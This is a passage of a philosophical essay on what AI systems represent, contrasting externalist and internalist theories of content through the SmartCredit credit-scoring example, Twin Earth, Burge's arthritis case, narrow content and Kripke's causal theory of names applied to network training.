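# What AI systems represent: explanations from their surroundings and from their internal workings

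## What it means to say that an AI system represents something

People routinely say that a credit program rates an applicant, a chess program keeps track of the board, or a chatbot answers a question about Paris. These descriptions imply that the system has representations, which are outputs or internal states that concern something beyond themselves and can be right or wrong about it. Physically, though, the system is hardware doing arithmetic, and a number doesn't by itself refer to a borrower or a city. Philosophers have long asked what connects a word or a thought to its object, and some now ask the same about artificial networks. Externalists answer that the connection depends partly on the system's history, environment and users, while internalists answer that it depends on the system's own states and how they are organised.

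Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, introduce the problem with an invented bank customer, Lucie. A program, SmartCredit, gives her a score of 550 out of 1,000, and the bank turns down her mortgage application. The bank tells her the number represents how creditworthy she is. Lucie asks what makes the number mean that. The bank shows her the program in full detail but still has no good answer.

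### Weights, activations and training

SmartCredit is a neural network made of simple units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between one layer and the next. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a mathematical function to the sum and passes the result on. In the story, the network has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, which is tiny by present standards. It takes Lucie's file as a list of about 100,000 numbers, including her number of Twitter followers, and outputs a single number.

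An algorithm sets the weights using millions of old cases, each with the score that a human assessor gave it. The programmers feed in a case and measure how far the output falls from the assessor's score, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the outputs come close to the human scores. With a different training set, the same starting network might have learned to sort people by political affiliation.

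Language models learn in much the same way, but their task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to improve those predictions (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Chatbots then receive further training on sample conversations and human rankings of their answers.

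A network's weights normally stay fixed after training and are the same for every applicant. Its activations are the numbers that its units take while it processes one particular input, so Lucie's differ from those of the next applicant. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to the difference between standing and active mental states in people. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, without actively thinking it. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would encode standing states and its activations would encode active ones. Since the activations of a layer form a list of numbers, researchers also treat them as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and speak of directions in that space.

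### Content and what carries it

The content of a state or output is what it is about or what it expresses. Cappelen and Dever compare the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with a sock, which is not about anything. The sentence presents the world as being a certain way, and it is true if the world is that way. A number can also have content. If 550 is Lucie's credit score, for example, it presents her as a risky borrower, and it is inaccurate if she is a safe one.

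The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as ink on paper, the digits on Lucie's screen, or a pattern of activations. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle, and the content is the layout of the land they depict.

The word "feature" blurs this distinction in interpretability research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects that the word sometimes means a component of the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. An earlier essay by Williams, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two influential papers. In one of them, features "are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to the input.

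Distinguishing the two senses also separates two lines of research. One concerns contents, for example whether a language model represents causal facts about real things or only grammar and which words tend to occur together. The other concerns vehicles, for example whether the vehicle of a given content is a single neuron or a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. Williams and colleagues also point out that machine-learning papers often use "representation" for any intermediate pattern of activation. In the narrower philosophical sense, a representation is an internal item with the function of encoding information about something external and so guiding behaviour. The dispute between externalists and internalists concerns representations in this sense.

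Reference is the relation between a word or state and the particular thing or kind it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) introduces it with names. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes it false, because the two names refer to different men. On the usual view, content includes more than reference. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both pick out Venus, but someone who does not know this may believe a sentence containing one name and doubt it when the other is substituted.

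A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain neural state in a frog, but bees occasionally trigger it too. Millière and Buckner note that if the state were about whatever causes it, its content would be "fly or bee" and the frog could never be mistaken. A theory of content therefore has to allow for misrepresentation.

Cappelen and Dever describe an artificial version of the case, a network trained to make a light blink when it is shown photographs of stop signs. The network may be responding to some complicated property of the image data, which they call S, that happened to accompany stop signs in the training photographs. A few strips of coloured tape on a sign can then keep the light off, although no human driver would be fooled. The network has made an error if its state is about stop signs, but not if its state is about S and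 the taped sign lacks S. We can't tell from the light alone which description is right.

Metasemantics is the theory of what makes a vehicle have the content it has. It is a semantic fact that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle. A metasemantic theory explains this fact, for example by tracing a chain of speakers from present uses of the name back to the man. In the Stanford entry's analogy, semantics is like recording a community's table manners, and metasemantics is like asking how any group comes to have its manners.

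### Four questions

Claims about what an AI system represents tend to run together four questions:

1. Which internal item carries content?
2. What content does it have?
3. What makes it have that content?
4. How can an investigator find out?

Suppose that an image classifier contains a unit that becomes active when a photograph shows a cat. The vehicle might be this unit or a larger pattern of activity that includes it. Its content might be cats, or cat-shaped things, including porcelain cats. It might be about cats because of the causal link from cats to photographs to the unit, the way later layers use its activity, the training that shaped it, or its links to other internal states. To test what it represents, an investigator might show the network thousands of pictures, or activate the unit artificially and observe the output.

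Lucie raises the first two questions together when she points to a unit in the middle of SmartCredit, reads off the number 13,483 and asks what it indicates about her. The bank replies that no single unit means anything, only the network as a whole. The bank offers no argument for this substantive claim about vehicles.

Most of the later disputes depend on the difference between what gives a state its content and what is evidence that it has that content. In *Radical interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone would find out about Karl in real life. The word "determine" makes the two questions easy to confuse because it can mean "find out", as when detectives determine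 who committed a crime, or "fix", as when parents determine a child's surname, and Lewis meant the second.

The philosopher Donald Davidson brought the example of sunburn into this debate. A doctor can often recognise sunburn from the skin alone, but it is sunburn only if solar radiation produced it. An indistinguishable patch of skin with another cause would not be sunburn. Part of what makes the diagnosis true therefore lies outside the body, even though the evidence for it is on the skin.

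Cappelen and Dever overlook this difference near the end of their book, where they conclude that content "cannot be found by looking at the internal computational structure" of a system. Their argument up to that point is about what fixes content. Even if outside facts help to fix it, internal states could still be excellent evidence of it, just as the state of someone's skin is excellent evidence of sunburn. To rule that out, they would have to show that internal states and outside facts don't correlate in the systems people actually study. A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by finding that a unit's activity correlates with cats and concluding that the unit's internal role is what makes it about cats. Chalmers more cautiously writes that if amplifying a unit's activity makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, "that is some evidence that the unit represents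 cats."

Still, researchers cannot study the evidence entirely independently of the theory. If a state's content depends on what training selected it to do, a correlation measured today is only indirect evidence of that selection, and the training record is more direct. Millière and Buckner draw a related conclusion. An experimenter may show that a state carries information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and that altering the state alters the verb. These results do not show whether the state can be correct or incorrect about the subject, or is only a link in a causal chain. A standard of correctness has to come from a theory of what the state has the function of representing.

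### Externalism and internalism

Externalism, applied to AI, is the view that content depends at least partly on facts outside the system, such as its history, environment or linguistic community. Externalists accept that internal facts matter but deny that they suffice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* similarly defines externalism as the view that what goes on in the body does not always fix the contents of the mind on its own, though it helps to fix them and may contribute a great deal. Cappelen and Dever likewise correct their first statement of the view by adding that the determination of content is not *uniquely* a computational matter. In one of their examples, human vision, an externalist would say that certain brain states represent faces partly because recognising faces helped our ancestors to survive, and a complete description of the neurons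 today would leave out that history.

Internalists hold that a system's internal states and their organisation determine the content of its representations, or at least the kind of content that explains its behaviour. On this view, two systems that are exactly alike inside must share that content, even if their surroundings and histories differ.

An internalist can accept that the environment causes internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* contrasts cancer with mosquito bites. Radiation can cause cancer, but having cancer is an internal condition of the body. Even a perfect imitation made by a surgeon is not a mosquito bite, because no mosquito made it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* draws the same contrast by defining externalism as dependence "in a constitutive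 manner" on the outside world. Both sides agree that training caused SmartCredit's weights. They disagree about whether, given those weights, the meaning of 550 still depends on the training cases having been credit cases.

Externalists and their opponents can agree about where representations are. Sunburn is on the skin even though the sun is part of what makes it sunburn, and an externalist can likewise say that a vehicle lies wholly within the network. The extended mind thesis, which holds that vehicles themselves may extend beyond the body, is a separate claim, and philosophers can accept either it or externalism without the other.

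The line between what is inside a system and what is outside it is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Brie Gertler that no way of drawing the line correctly classifies all the familiar views as internalist or externalist. The line is even harder to draw for software, because programs can easily be split into subprograms or merged into larger ones. It is hard to say, for example, whether a database attached to a chatbot is part of the system. For a trained network, a workable convention is to count its weights, activations and computations as internal, and its training history, its designers, its users and the things its data describe as external.

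### Horizontal and vertical explanation

Cappelen and Dever distinguish between vertical and horizontal explanations of what an AI system represents. A vertical explanation is based on the system's own levels of organisation, from single units up to whole algorithms. A horizontal explanation is based on the system's relations to the people, practices and things around it or in its past.

Their example of successful vertical explanation is a few lines of code that test whether a number is prime. Given 5009, the program divides it by each whole number from 2 to 5008. If a division leaves no remainder, the program prints that the number is not prime and stops. If every division leaves a remainder, it prints "5009 is a prime number". A number above 1 is prime if its only divisors are itself and 1, so anyone who reads the code can see why the output means what it does.

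Even this explanation is incomplete. Cappelen and Dever concede in a footnote that it assumes that a symbol in the code stands for division, which they would explain at a lower level of the machine. The code also doesn't explain why the printed words mean what they do. The programmer could have typed anything between the quotation marks, and "prime" means *prime* because of how English speakers use it. The code does explain why the sentence appears for exactly the right numbers, but no one can work out even that much from SmartCredit's 150,000 weights.

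Money illustrates horizontal explanation. Someone who puts a banknote under a microscope to learn what makes it valuable won't find the answer in its atoms, its molecules or the threads in its paper, because its value depends at least partly on its relation to people and their practices. On this account, what an AI system represents likewise depends at least partly on its relation to things outside it.

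The banknote analogy works well for what fixes value but poorly for how people detect it, since a cashier who doubts a note does look for the security thread. It also leaves out one reason researchers look inside networks. The content of an internal state is supposed to help explain what the network does next, whereas a banknote's value does not help explain how its fibres hold together.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms, the organised parts that together produce that behaviour. They look for circuits, such as the part of a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and for internal states that stand for things. They read activations with probes (small classifiers trained to detect a chosen property) and sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a few active components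 from a very large set). They also change activations to see what else changes.

When Cappelen and Dever wrote, a prominent line of such work visualised what particular parts of a network respond to. They placed it on the vertical side, along with two other reactions to the obscurity of neural networks: the sceptical view that the systems have no content, and the view that their contents are too alien for humans to grasp. They argued that content is a problem about environment and society, and that all three reactions wrongly treat it as a problem about computational detail. A researcher who finds no content in single neurons tries groups of neurons, then larger structures, as the investigator with the microscope moves from atoms to threads.

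That fairly describes where interpretability researchers look, but it is less clear that it describes what they must believe. A person can search inside a network for evidence without holding that the inside determines what the network represents, and anyone who records which pictures activate a unit is already relating it to something outside the network. Chalmers, writing four years later in support of mechanistic interpretability, describes the task as getting from the computational facts about a system, "plus relevant environmental facts", to what it believes and wants. His list of computational facts includes the network's history, which is where many externalists would begin.

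## Thought experiments about identical systems in different surroundings

Since the 1970s, philosophers have tested externalism and internalism by imagining duplicates, usually people, who are exactly alike inside but live in different surroundings. Such cases are less fanciful for software, because anyone can copy a trained network exactly.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth, down to having people who speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rain seems just like water, but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. He then goes back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. A man on Earth, Oscar, and his counterpart on Twin Earth have the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue, and both call the local liquid "water". Putnam returned to the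 case in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). His argument has five steps:

1. In 1750 Oscar and his twin are in the same internal state.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, and his twin's word "water" refers to XYZ.
3. So a speaker's internal state does not by itself determine what his words refer to.
4. Words with the same meaning refer to the same things.
5. So a speaker's internal state does not by itself determine what his words mean.

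The case is meant to vary the physical surroundings while holding the two men's internal states fixed. Strictly speaking, it doesn't hold them fixed, because human bodies consist mostly of water, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out. Putnam's other examples avoid this flaw. In one of them, aluminium and molybdenum are swapped on Twin Earth, and so are their names. Ordinary speakers on both planets cook with pans they call "aluminium" and cannot tell the two metals apart, but the word refers to aluminium on Earth and to molybdenum on Twin Earth.

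Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Putnam defends it, starting from how people explain the word "water". Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means the liquid in the glass and anything else that is the same liquid. Finding out what else is the same liquid may take a great deal of science. An English speaker in 1750 would have called XYZ "water", but on Putnam's view this would have been a mistake that later chemists could correct. "Water" therefore refers to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around the speaker, which makes it a little like "here" or "I".

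Someone can also say that Twin Earth has water too, and that there are two kinds of water. Putnam can't prove this wrong and relies on the judgement that most people share when they hear the story. Premise 4 can also be challenged, since "I" arguably has the same meaning for everyone but refers to a different person depending on who says it. Putnam responds by imagining that people on Twin Earth came to pronounce their word "quaxel". On the rival view, "water" and "quaxel" would be synonyms even though they name different liquids, which he finds hard to believe.

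Putnam also gave an example set on Earth. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he had exactly the same concept of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

### The arthritis case

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, put this reliance on other people at the centre of his argument and applied it to beliefs as well as words. It can be set out in four steps:

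1. A patient has many ordinary, true beliefs about his arthritis, and he also believes, falsely, that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. He could have had the same bodily history, behaviour and experiences in a community that used "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community he would not have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, because nobody's word "arthritis" would have meant arthritis and he had no other way to pick up the notion.
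4. So what a person believes depends partly on how other people use words.

Burge changes only the linguistic community. The patient's body and the ailment in his thigh stay the same, but his actual belief is false, while the belief he would have had in the other community could be true. The argument doesn't depend on a hidden chemical nature like that of water. Burge gives similar examples about sofas and contracts, which people define.

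The philosopher Gabriel Segal rejects both thought experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He finds it odd to say that the patient has the concept of arthritis, since arthritis just is inflammation of the joints. He thinks the patient has a broader concept, for which English has no word. In reply to Putnam, Segal points to phlogiston, a substance that early chemists believed in but that does not exist. Their concept of phlogiston still guided their reasoning, although no real substance could have contributed to its content. Segal suspects that the concept of water guides reasoning in the same way.

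His reading of the arthritis case does not easily explain what Burge's patient does next. When the doctor says that arthritis affects only joints, the patient gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. If he had meant some broader ailment, the doctor's remark would have given him no reason to change his mind. But this reply works only for thinkers who defer to experts. For this reason, the philosopher Michael McKinsey denies that the case shows that every ascription of content depends on the social environment. An image classifier, for example, cannot accept a correction in conversation, even though experts may have supplied all its training labels.

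### Fodor's methodological solipsism

Putnam used the name "methodological solipsism" for an assumption he opposed, that psychology should deal only with states that don't presuppose the existence of anything besides the person who has them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor adopted the name and defended the idea in *Methodological Solipsism* (1980), reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*. He argued that if thinking is computation, mental processes can respond only to the form of a representation, roughly its shape or syntax, and not to whether it is true or what it refers to. He called this the formality condition.

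One of Fodor's examples is an early AI program by Terry Winograd that moved imaginary blocks about, reported on where they were and discussed its plans in something like English. Winograd had set up the program's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, so all its "beliefs" were false, but this made no difference to its computations. Fodor describes it as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot." He also imagines a machine that answers a baseball question by printing "Robin Roberts, who won 28". The programmer may take this as a statement about the pitcher, but the machine's computations would run the same way under any other interpretation.

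Fodor accepted that reference depends partly on surroundings. His own thoughts about Roberts concerned Roberts because of some causal facts about how the two men were placed in the world. But he argued that how a person thinks of something explains their behaviour, rather than which thing the thought refers to. Oedipus courts Jocasta because he thinks of her as Jocasta. He doesn't know that she is his mother, and he would behave very differently if he thought of her that way. Similarly, two people who each think "I'm ill" will tend to act alike, although their thoughts concern different people and one of them may be healthy.

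He also had a practical argument against an externalist psychology. To state laws that connect thoughts with their objects, psychologists would need scientific descriptions of the objects, such as "NaCl" for salt. Since people can think about anything, psychologists would have to wait until all the other sciences were finished. This may be a good reason not to look for general laws of reference, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the surroundings of a particular network, because finding out what its training labels recorded usually requires checking documents rather than making new scientific discoveries.

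### The causal argument

In the later 1980s Fodor turned the point about behaviour into an argument that there must be a kind of content that duplicates share. The usual names for the two kinds are *wide content*, which can differ between internally identical systems in different surroundings, and *narrow content*, which such systems must have in common. The argument goes:

1. Mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their content.
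2. A thing's causal powers depend only on its internal properties, so exact duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Exact duplicates can differ in wide content.
4. So the content by virtue of which mental states cause behaviour is narrow.

Two considerations support premise 2. First, causes act locally, so surroundings can affect what someone does only by first affecting what is inside them. Second, to compare the powers of two things fairly, we have to compare them in the same surroundings. For example, an astronaut who can lift 100 kilograms on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than someone who can't lift 100 kilograms on Earth.

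Burge accepts that causes act locally but denies that scientists must therefore classify them by internal properties alone. Biologists would distinguish a heart from a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could swap the two successfully, because they identify what an organ does relative to its normal surroundings. Fodor later weakened premise 2, and by 1995 he had given up the view that psychology needs narrow content.

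For a neural network, premise 2 is plainly true when behaviour is described as numbers, because the same weights and input give the same output wherever the computer is. But people rarely want only the number explained. If they ask why a system turned down risky borrowers, their description of its behaviour already mentions borrowers, and an externalist can say that the explanation must mention them too.

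### Narrow content as a function

If Oscar and his twin share a content, it can't be that water is wet, since only Oscar believes that. The best-known proposal, from Stephen White and Fodor, defines the shared content by what it does. A narrow content is a function, in the mathematical sense, that takes a context as its input and gives a wide content as its output. For the thought that Oscar and his twin both express as "water is wet":

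- *f*(Earth) = that H2O is wet
- *f*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

The context has to include the thinker's past. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H2O the next morning and would mistake the local liquid for it. What his thought is about depends on its anchoring, the process that first tied it to a particular liquid.

Philosophers often treat wide contents also as functions, from possible situations to true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the two functions fit together using the example of Oscar, who looks at a beaker and thinks "that beaker contains water". Each row of the table below is a context, and its entries show in which situations the thought would be true if it had arisen in that context.

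| Context of the thought | Situation 1: XYZ in beaker | Situation 2: H2O in beaker | Situation 3: sulfuric acid in beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anchored in XYZ, with XYZ in the beaker | **True** | False | False |
| 2. Anchored in H2O, with H2O in the beaker | False | **True** | False |
| 3. Anchored in H2O, with acid in the beaker | False | True | **False** |

On White and Fodor's proposal, the whole table represents the narrow content. Each row represents a wide content. The diagonal, in bold, shows whether the thought is true in the situation in which Oscar has it. Oscar doesn't know which row applies to him, because he doesn't know the chemistry. But he does know, in effect, that his thought is true if the beaker holds the liquid he has always called water, and the diagonal records this.

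Chalmers agrees that narrow content can be true or false but argues for this differently. In *The Components of Content* (2002), he divides the content of a thought into two parts, which he calls epistemic and subjunctive. The epistemic part is narrow. It is a function that assigns true or false to each scenario. A scenario is a complete way the world might turn out to be that pure reasoning can't rule out. To find the function's value for a scenario, the thinker supposes that the scenario is actual and asks whether the thought is then true. If the lakes turn out to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ, so Oscar's thought "water is XYZ" is true in that scenario. The subjunctive part is wide and concerns whether the thought would have been true if the world had been different. Given that water is H2O, lakes full of XYZ would not have been lakes full of water.

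The same method covers the arthritis case. In *Reply to Schiffer's "Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics"*, Chalmers says that a deferential concept of arthritis picks out, in each scenario, roughly whatever the thinker's community calls "arthritis". The thoughts of Burge's patient would then have the same narrow content in both communities, though he would be thinking about a different disease in each.

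### Objections to narrow content

Fodor noticed that narrow content, understood as a function from contexts to wide contents, seems impossible to put into words. To state the narrow content of Oscar's thought in English, we would need a sentence that means the same. But English sentences have wide contents, so "water is wet" expresses more than the narrow content. A description such as "the colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky around here is wet" comes closer, but "liquid" and "sky" may also have wide contents, and replacing them with further descriptions may only repeat the problem. Chalmers describes his scenarios using only neutral terms, for which nobody can construct a Twin Earth case, but his critics doubt that enough such terms exist.

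The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because a table of inputs and outputs can specify a function that has no name. But such a table is little help to an investigator, because it doesn't show how to find the function for a given internal state. Only someone who already knew how context fixes wide content could fill in the table about the beaker.

A related complaint is that a function from contexts shouldn't be called "content", since by itself it is neither true nor false. Suppose that Lake Superior were full of XYZ. The twin's thought "Lake Superior is full of water" would be true and Oscar's would be false, though they share a narrow content. The diagonal answers this complaint, but it faces a difficulty raised by the philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker. To build the table, we have to imagine the same thought in other contexts, so something about it must stay the same.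 If only its physical form stays the same, there will be contexts in which that form means that dogs have fur. If its wide content must stay the same, the table can't include the twin's thought. If its narrow content must stay the same, the definition is circular.

Chalmers's version requires a thinker who can suppose that a scenario is actual and draw conclusions from it, though the thought need not exist in every scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether this can work for animals. It is even less clear how to apply it to a network that only turns an image into a single number. A chatbot can at least answer "If the lakes are full of XYZ, is water XYZ?"

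In the book *Narrow Content* (2018), Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that no narrow content is likely to be theoretically useful. They imagine Mirror Man, whose brain has two perfectly symmetrical halves. Each half contains the thought "Kit is human", but one thought is about a person on his left and the other is about a wax replica on his right. The two thoughts are exactly alike internally, so they must share a narrow content. They also belong to the same thinker at the same time, yet only one is true. Some defenders answer that Mirror Man is really two thinkers. Chalmers suggests relaxing the definition of narrow content so that internal facts include which particular thought is in question, a view he calls "internalist enough to be interesting". Software could have the same structure. For example, a program could run two copies of one subnetwork, each processing input from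 a different camera.

### Two hospitals, one set of weights

Imagine two hospitals that each train a network on photographs of skin lesions labeled 1 or 0. Both networks learn to output a number between 0 and 1. The first hospital labels a photograph 1 if a biopsy found cancer. The second labels it 1 if a doctor referred the patient to surgery, and some of those patients had lesions that were harmless but painful. By a coincidence as unlikely as Twin Earth, the two hospitals' image files and labels are numerically identical.

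Both hospitals start from the same weights and show the network the same files in the same order. At each step the training algorithm computes

new weights = old weights − *r* × *g*(old weights, image, label)

where *r* is a small fixed number and *g* measures how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. Nothing in this formula refers to biopsies or surgeons. Since the weights are equal at the start and every step uses equal numbers, they are equal after every step, and the two finished networks are the same bit for bit.

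Now each hospital photographs a new patient with a painful but harmless lesion. The image files are again identical, and both networks output 0.9. Doctors at both hospitals refer their patient to surgery. The first network's output is badly misleading if it represents how likely cancer is, while the second's is about right if it represents how likely referral is. Because one output seems accurate and the other inaccurate, an externalist concludes that they have different contents.

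The externalist still has to say which outside fact determines what each system represents. It could be the property that the labelled cases actually share, or the property the labellers had in mind. In the story so far, the two answers agree. They would differ if every patient the second hospital referred also happened to have cancer, although nobody there had checked. The positive cases would then share both properties, and only the labellers' intentions would favour referral over cancer.

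An internalist can reply that both networks represent the same thing and the hospitals just use the output differently, as Fodor's programmer chooses to read the printout as a statement about Roberts. The shared content might be a visual pattern, perhaps a dark patch with an uneven edge. Or it might be a function that yields "likely cancer" given the first hospital's labelling practice and "likely referral" given the second's. The shared content can be roughly worded as "this image resembles the ones with the label 1". That is not strictly narrow, since an identical network that had never been trained would have no earlier images to refer to. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that narrowness may come in degrees. A content is narrower the more we can change the surroundings without changing it, and this one is narrower than cancer or referral.

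Inspecting the weights could show both hospitals which parts of a photograph raise the output, or whether the network relies on a ruler laid beside the lesion, but it could not show which hospital a network came from. Any method that uses only the weights must return the same answer for both networks, so if their contents differ, it will be wrong about at least one. Adding the image files and labels would not help, because they are identical too. The investigator would have to read a document or ask a member of staff to learn what the 1s and 0s stood for.

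In real hospitals, though, biopsies and referrals would sometimes disagree. If they disagreed for 5 per cent of 10,000 patients, 500 labels would differ, and the two sets of weights would almost certainly differ too. An investigator could then compare how the networks respond to harmless lesions that doctors tend to refer. The thought experiment assumes there is no such evidence, so it can't show that the evidence is usually missing.

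### Copied networks

Most identical networks are copies of the same file, unlike the two hospitals' networks, which match by coincidence. Suppose the first hospital emails its network to a clinic in another country. The clinic's copy has never itself been trained. If a network's content depended only on the history of that copy, its output would not be about cancer when it arrived, and every downloaded program would lose its content. An externalist will more plausibly say that copying passes content on, much as later speakers inherit the reference of the name "Aristotle" from earlier ones.

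On this answer, the clinic's copy has the same content as the first hospital's network because it descends from that network. The second hospital's network is just as similar to the first's, but their contents differ because neither descends from the other. The answer also leaves open how long an inherited content lasts. Philosophers who discuss Oscar's move to Twin Earth often suppose that after enough years there his thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ. If the clinic used its copy for years only to predict which patients a surgeon would accept, the output might likewise come to be about that, even though no weight had changed. The example doesn't settle whether the hospital's training or the clinic's use matters more to the content.

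### How far judgements about duplicates reach

A single pair of duplicates with different contents refutes the claim that internal states always fix content. Anyone who accepts Putnam's judgement about water, or the judgement that the hospitals' networks are right and wrong about different things, has to accept that content depends partly on surroundings. But it may depend on them only slightly. Two theories can agree about the hospitals even if one holds that the labels determine nearly all of a network's content and the other holds that they only decide between two visually similar categories.

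The judgements are also less firm than the arguments require. Fodor imagines two people who each think "Lake Erie is wet", but about different lakes with that name. He is inclined to say that they have different thoughts, but also that for some purposes they have the same thought.

The difference matters to an engineer only for some tasks. To predict what either hospital's network will output for a new file, or to explain why it fails on blurred photographs, the engineer needs only the weights and some images. But if the first hospital borrows the second's network to screen for cancer, the engineer has to know that a 1 meant a referral, which they can't learn from the weights.

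## An externalist theory built for AI systems

The two hospitals' networks suggest that outside facts help determine what an output means, but they don't show which ones. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever try to identify those facts for SmartCredit, the program behind Lucie's refused mortgage. They take an externalist theory of names, remove the parts that apply only to people, and ask whether the rest can explain why an output means "high risk".

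### Kripke's account of names

The theory comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt found the proof and Gödel stole it. On the descriptive view, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they are talking about Gödel and believe something false about him.

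For Kripke, what ties the name to the man is its history, which has three stages:

1. *Anchoring.* Someone introduces the name for a particular person, as parents do when they name a baby.
2. *Transmission.* Other people learn the name from those who already use it. Each of them intends to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from.
3. *Use.* A later speaker refers to the person at the start of the chain, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about that person.

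A name's reference is not passed on unless the person who hears the name intends to keep that reference. In one of Kripke's examples, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. A causal chain still leads from the emperor to the new name, but the name refers to the aardvark because the owner never meant to keep the old reference.

"High risk" is a predicate, so it is more like "gold" than like the name "Gödel". Kripke extended his account of names to words like "gold". On his account, people introduced "gold" for the substance in certain samples, and the word refers to whatever substance nearly all of those samples contain. Putnam held a similar view of "water".

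### Why a network does not fit

SmartCredit never met a borrower and decided what to call her, and it doesn't intend to use "high risk" as the human assessors did. *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, Mścisławski's (2022) review of the book, highlights three difficulties that Cappelen and Dever find in applying Kripke's theory here: identifying the anchoring event, defining the chain of transmission, and explaining how an AI system could belong to a chain of communication.

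*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) gives two examples of other theories of meaning that have a similar problem. Paul Grice held that what an utterance means depends on what the speaker intends to communicate, so his theory excludes any system without intentions. Donald Davidson held, roughly, that meaning depends on which interpretation makes the best rational sense of a speaker's perceptions and actions, so his theory excludes any system that neither perceives nor acts.

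The 2024 paper mentions that the programmers' intentions could perhaps stand in for the missing ones, but intentions alone don't seem to be enough. A programmer could attach the words "high risk" to the output of a random number generator and sincerely intend them to describe Lucie. The words would still have their English meaning, but nothing in the program would represent her finances.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the output of a large language model (LLM) has literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind it, that language models can't plausibly have these intentions, and that deference to other speakers can't replace them. Readers may still learn true things from the output. Cappelen and Dever instead treat the absence of intentions as a reason to revise the theory that requires them, because philosophers wrote it with only human speakers in mind.

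### Removing the human details

Cappelen and Dever call their view de-anthropocentrized externalism. They start with an externalist theory that works for people, find the parts that are there only because its inventors were thinking about people, and replace them with more general ones. The resulting theory should cover both people and machines.

It is hard to decide how far to generalise the idea of anchoring. If anchoring requires a person who points at something and intends to name it, no network's output can be anchored. But if any past event that influenced the output is enough, SmartCredit's scores might be about the power station that supplied the electricity. A useful requirement lies somewhere between these, and the method doesn't determine where.

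The 2024 paper uses a pet rock to illustrate the danger of abstracting too far from the human case. Alex claims that the rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, follows no conventions and belongs to no causal chain of speakers. Alex replies that these are human requirements, and that rocks mean things by having quartz crystals in certain places. Alex has abstracted from everything human but has given no reason to think the crystals have anything to do with meaning.

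Cappelen and Dever compare this to explaining a recession in a society without money or jobs. Unemployment and interest rates can't be what makes it a recession. A slump in barter might be, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity, but everyone needing a haircut couldn't be. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, a theory of content for machines has to include facts that could give an output truth conditions. Quartz crystals can't do this, but labelled training cases might, because they divide applicants into those the label applies to and those it doesn't.

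### Training as anchoring

For SmartCredit, the proposal is that training does what naming a baby does in Kripke's account. Fitting the network to past cases that assessors labelled by hand anchors one of its outputs to the property of being high risk. Nobody needs to suppose that the network intended anything. The remaining stages have natural counterparts:

| Stage | A person's name | SmartCredit's "high risk" |
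|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Someone introduces the name for a person | Training fits the output to cases that assessors labelled |
| Transmission | Speakers learn the name and intend to keep its reference | Engineers copy the trained weights to the bank's computers |
| Use | A speaker says the name | The network processes Lucie's file and gives the output |

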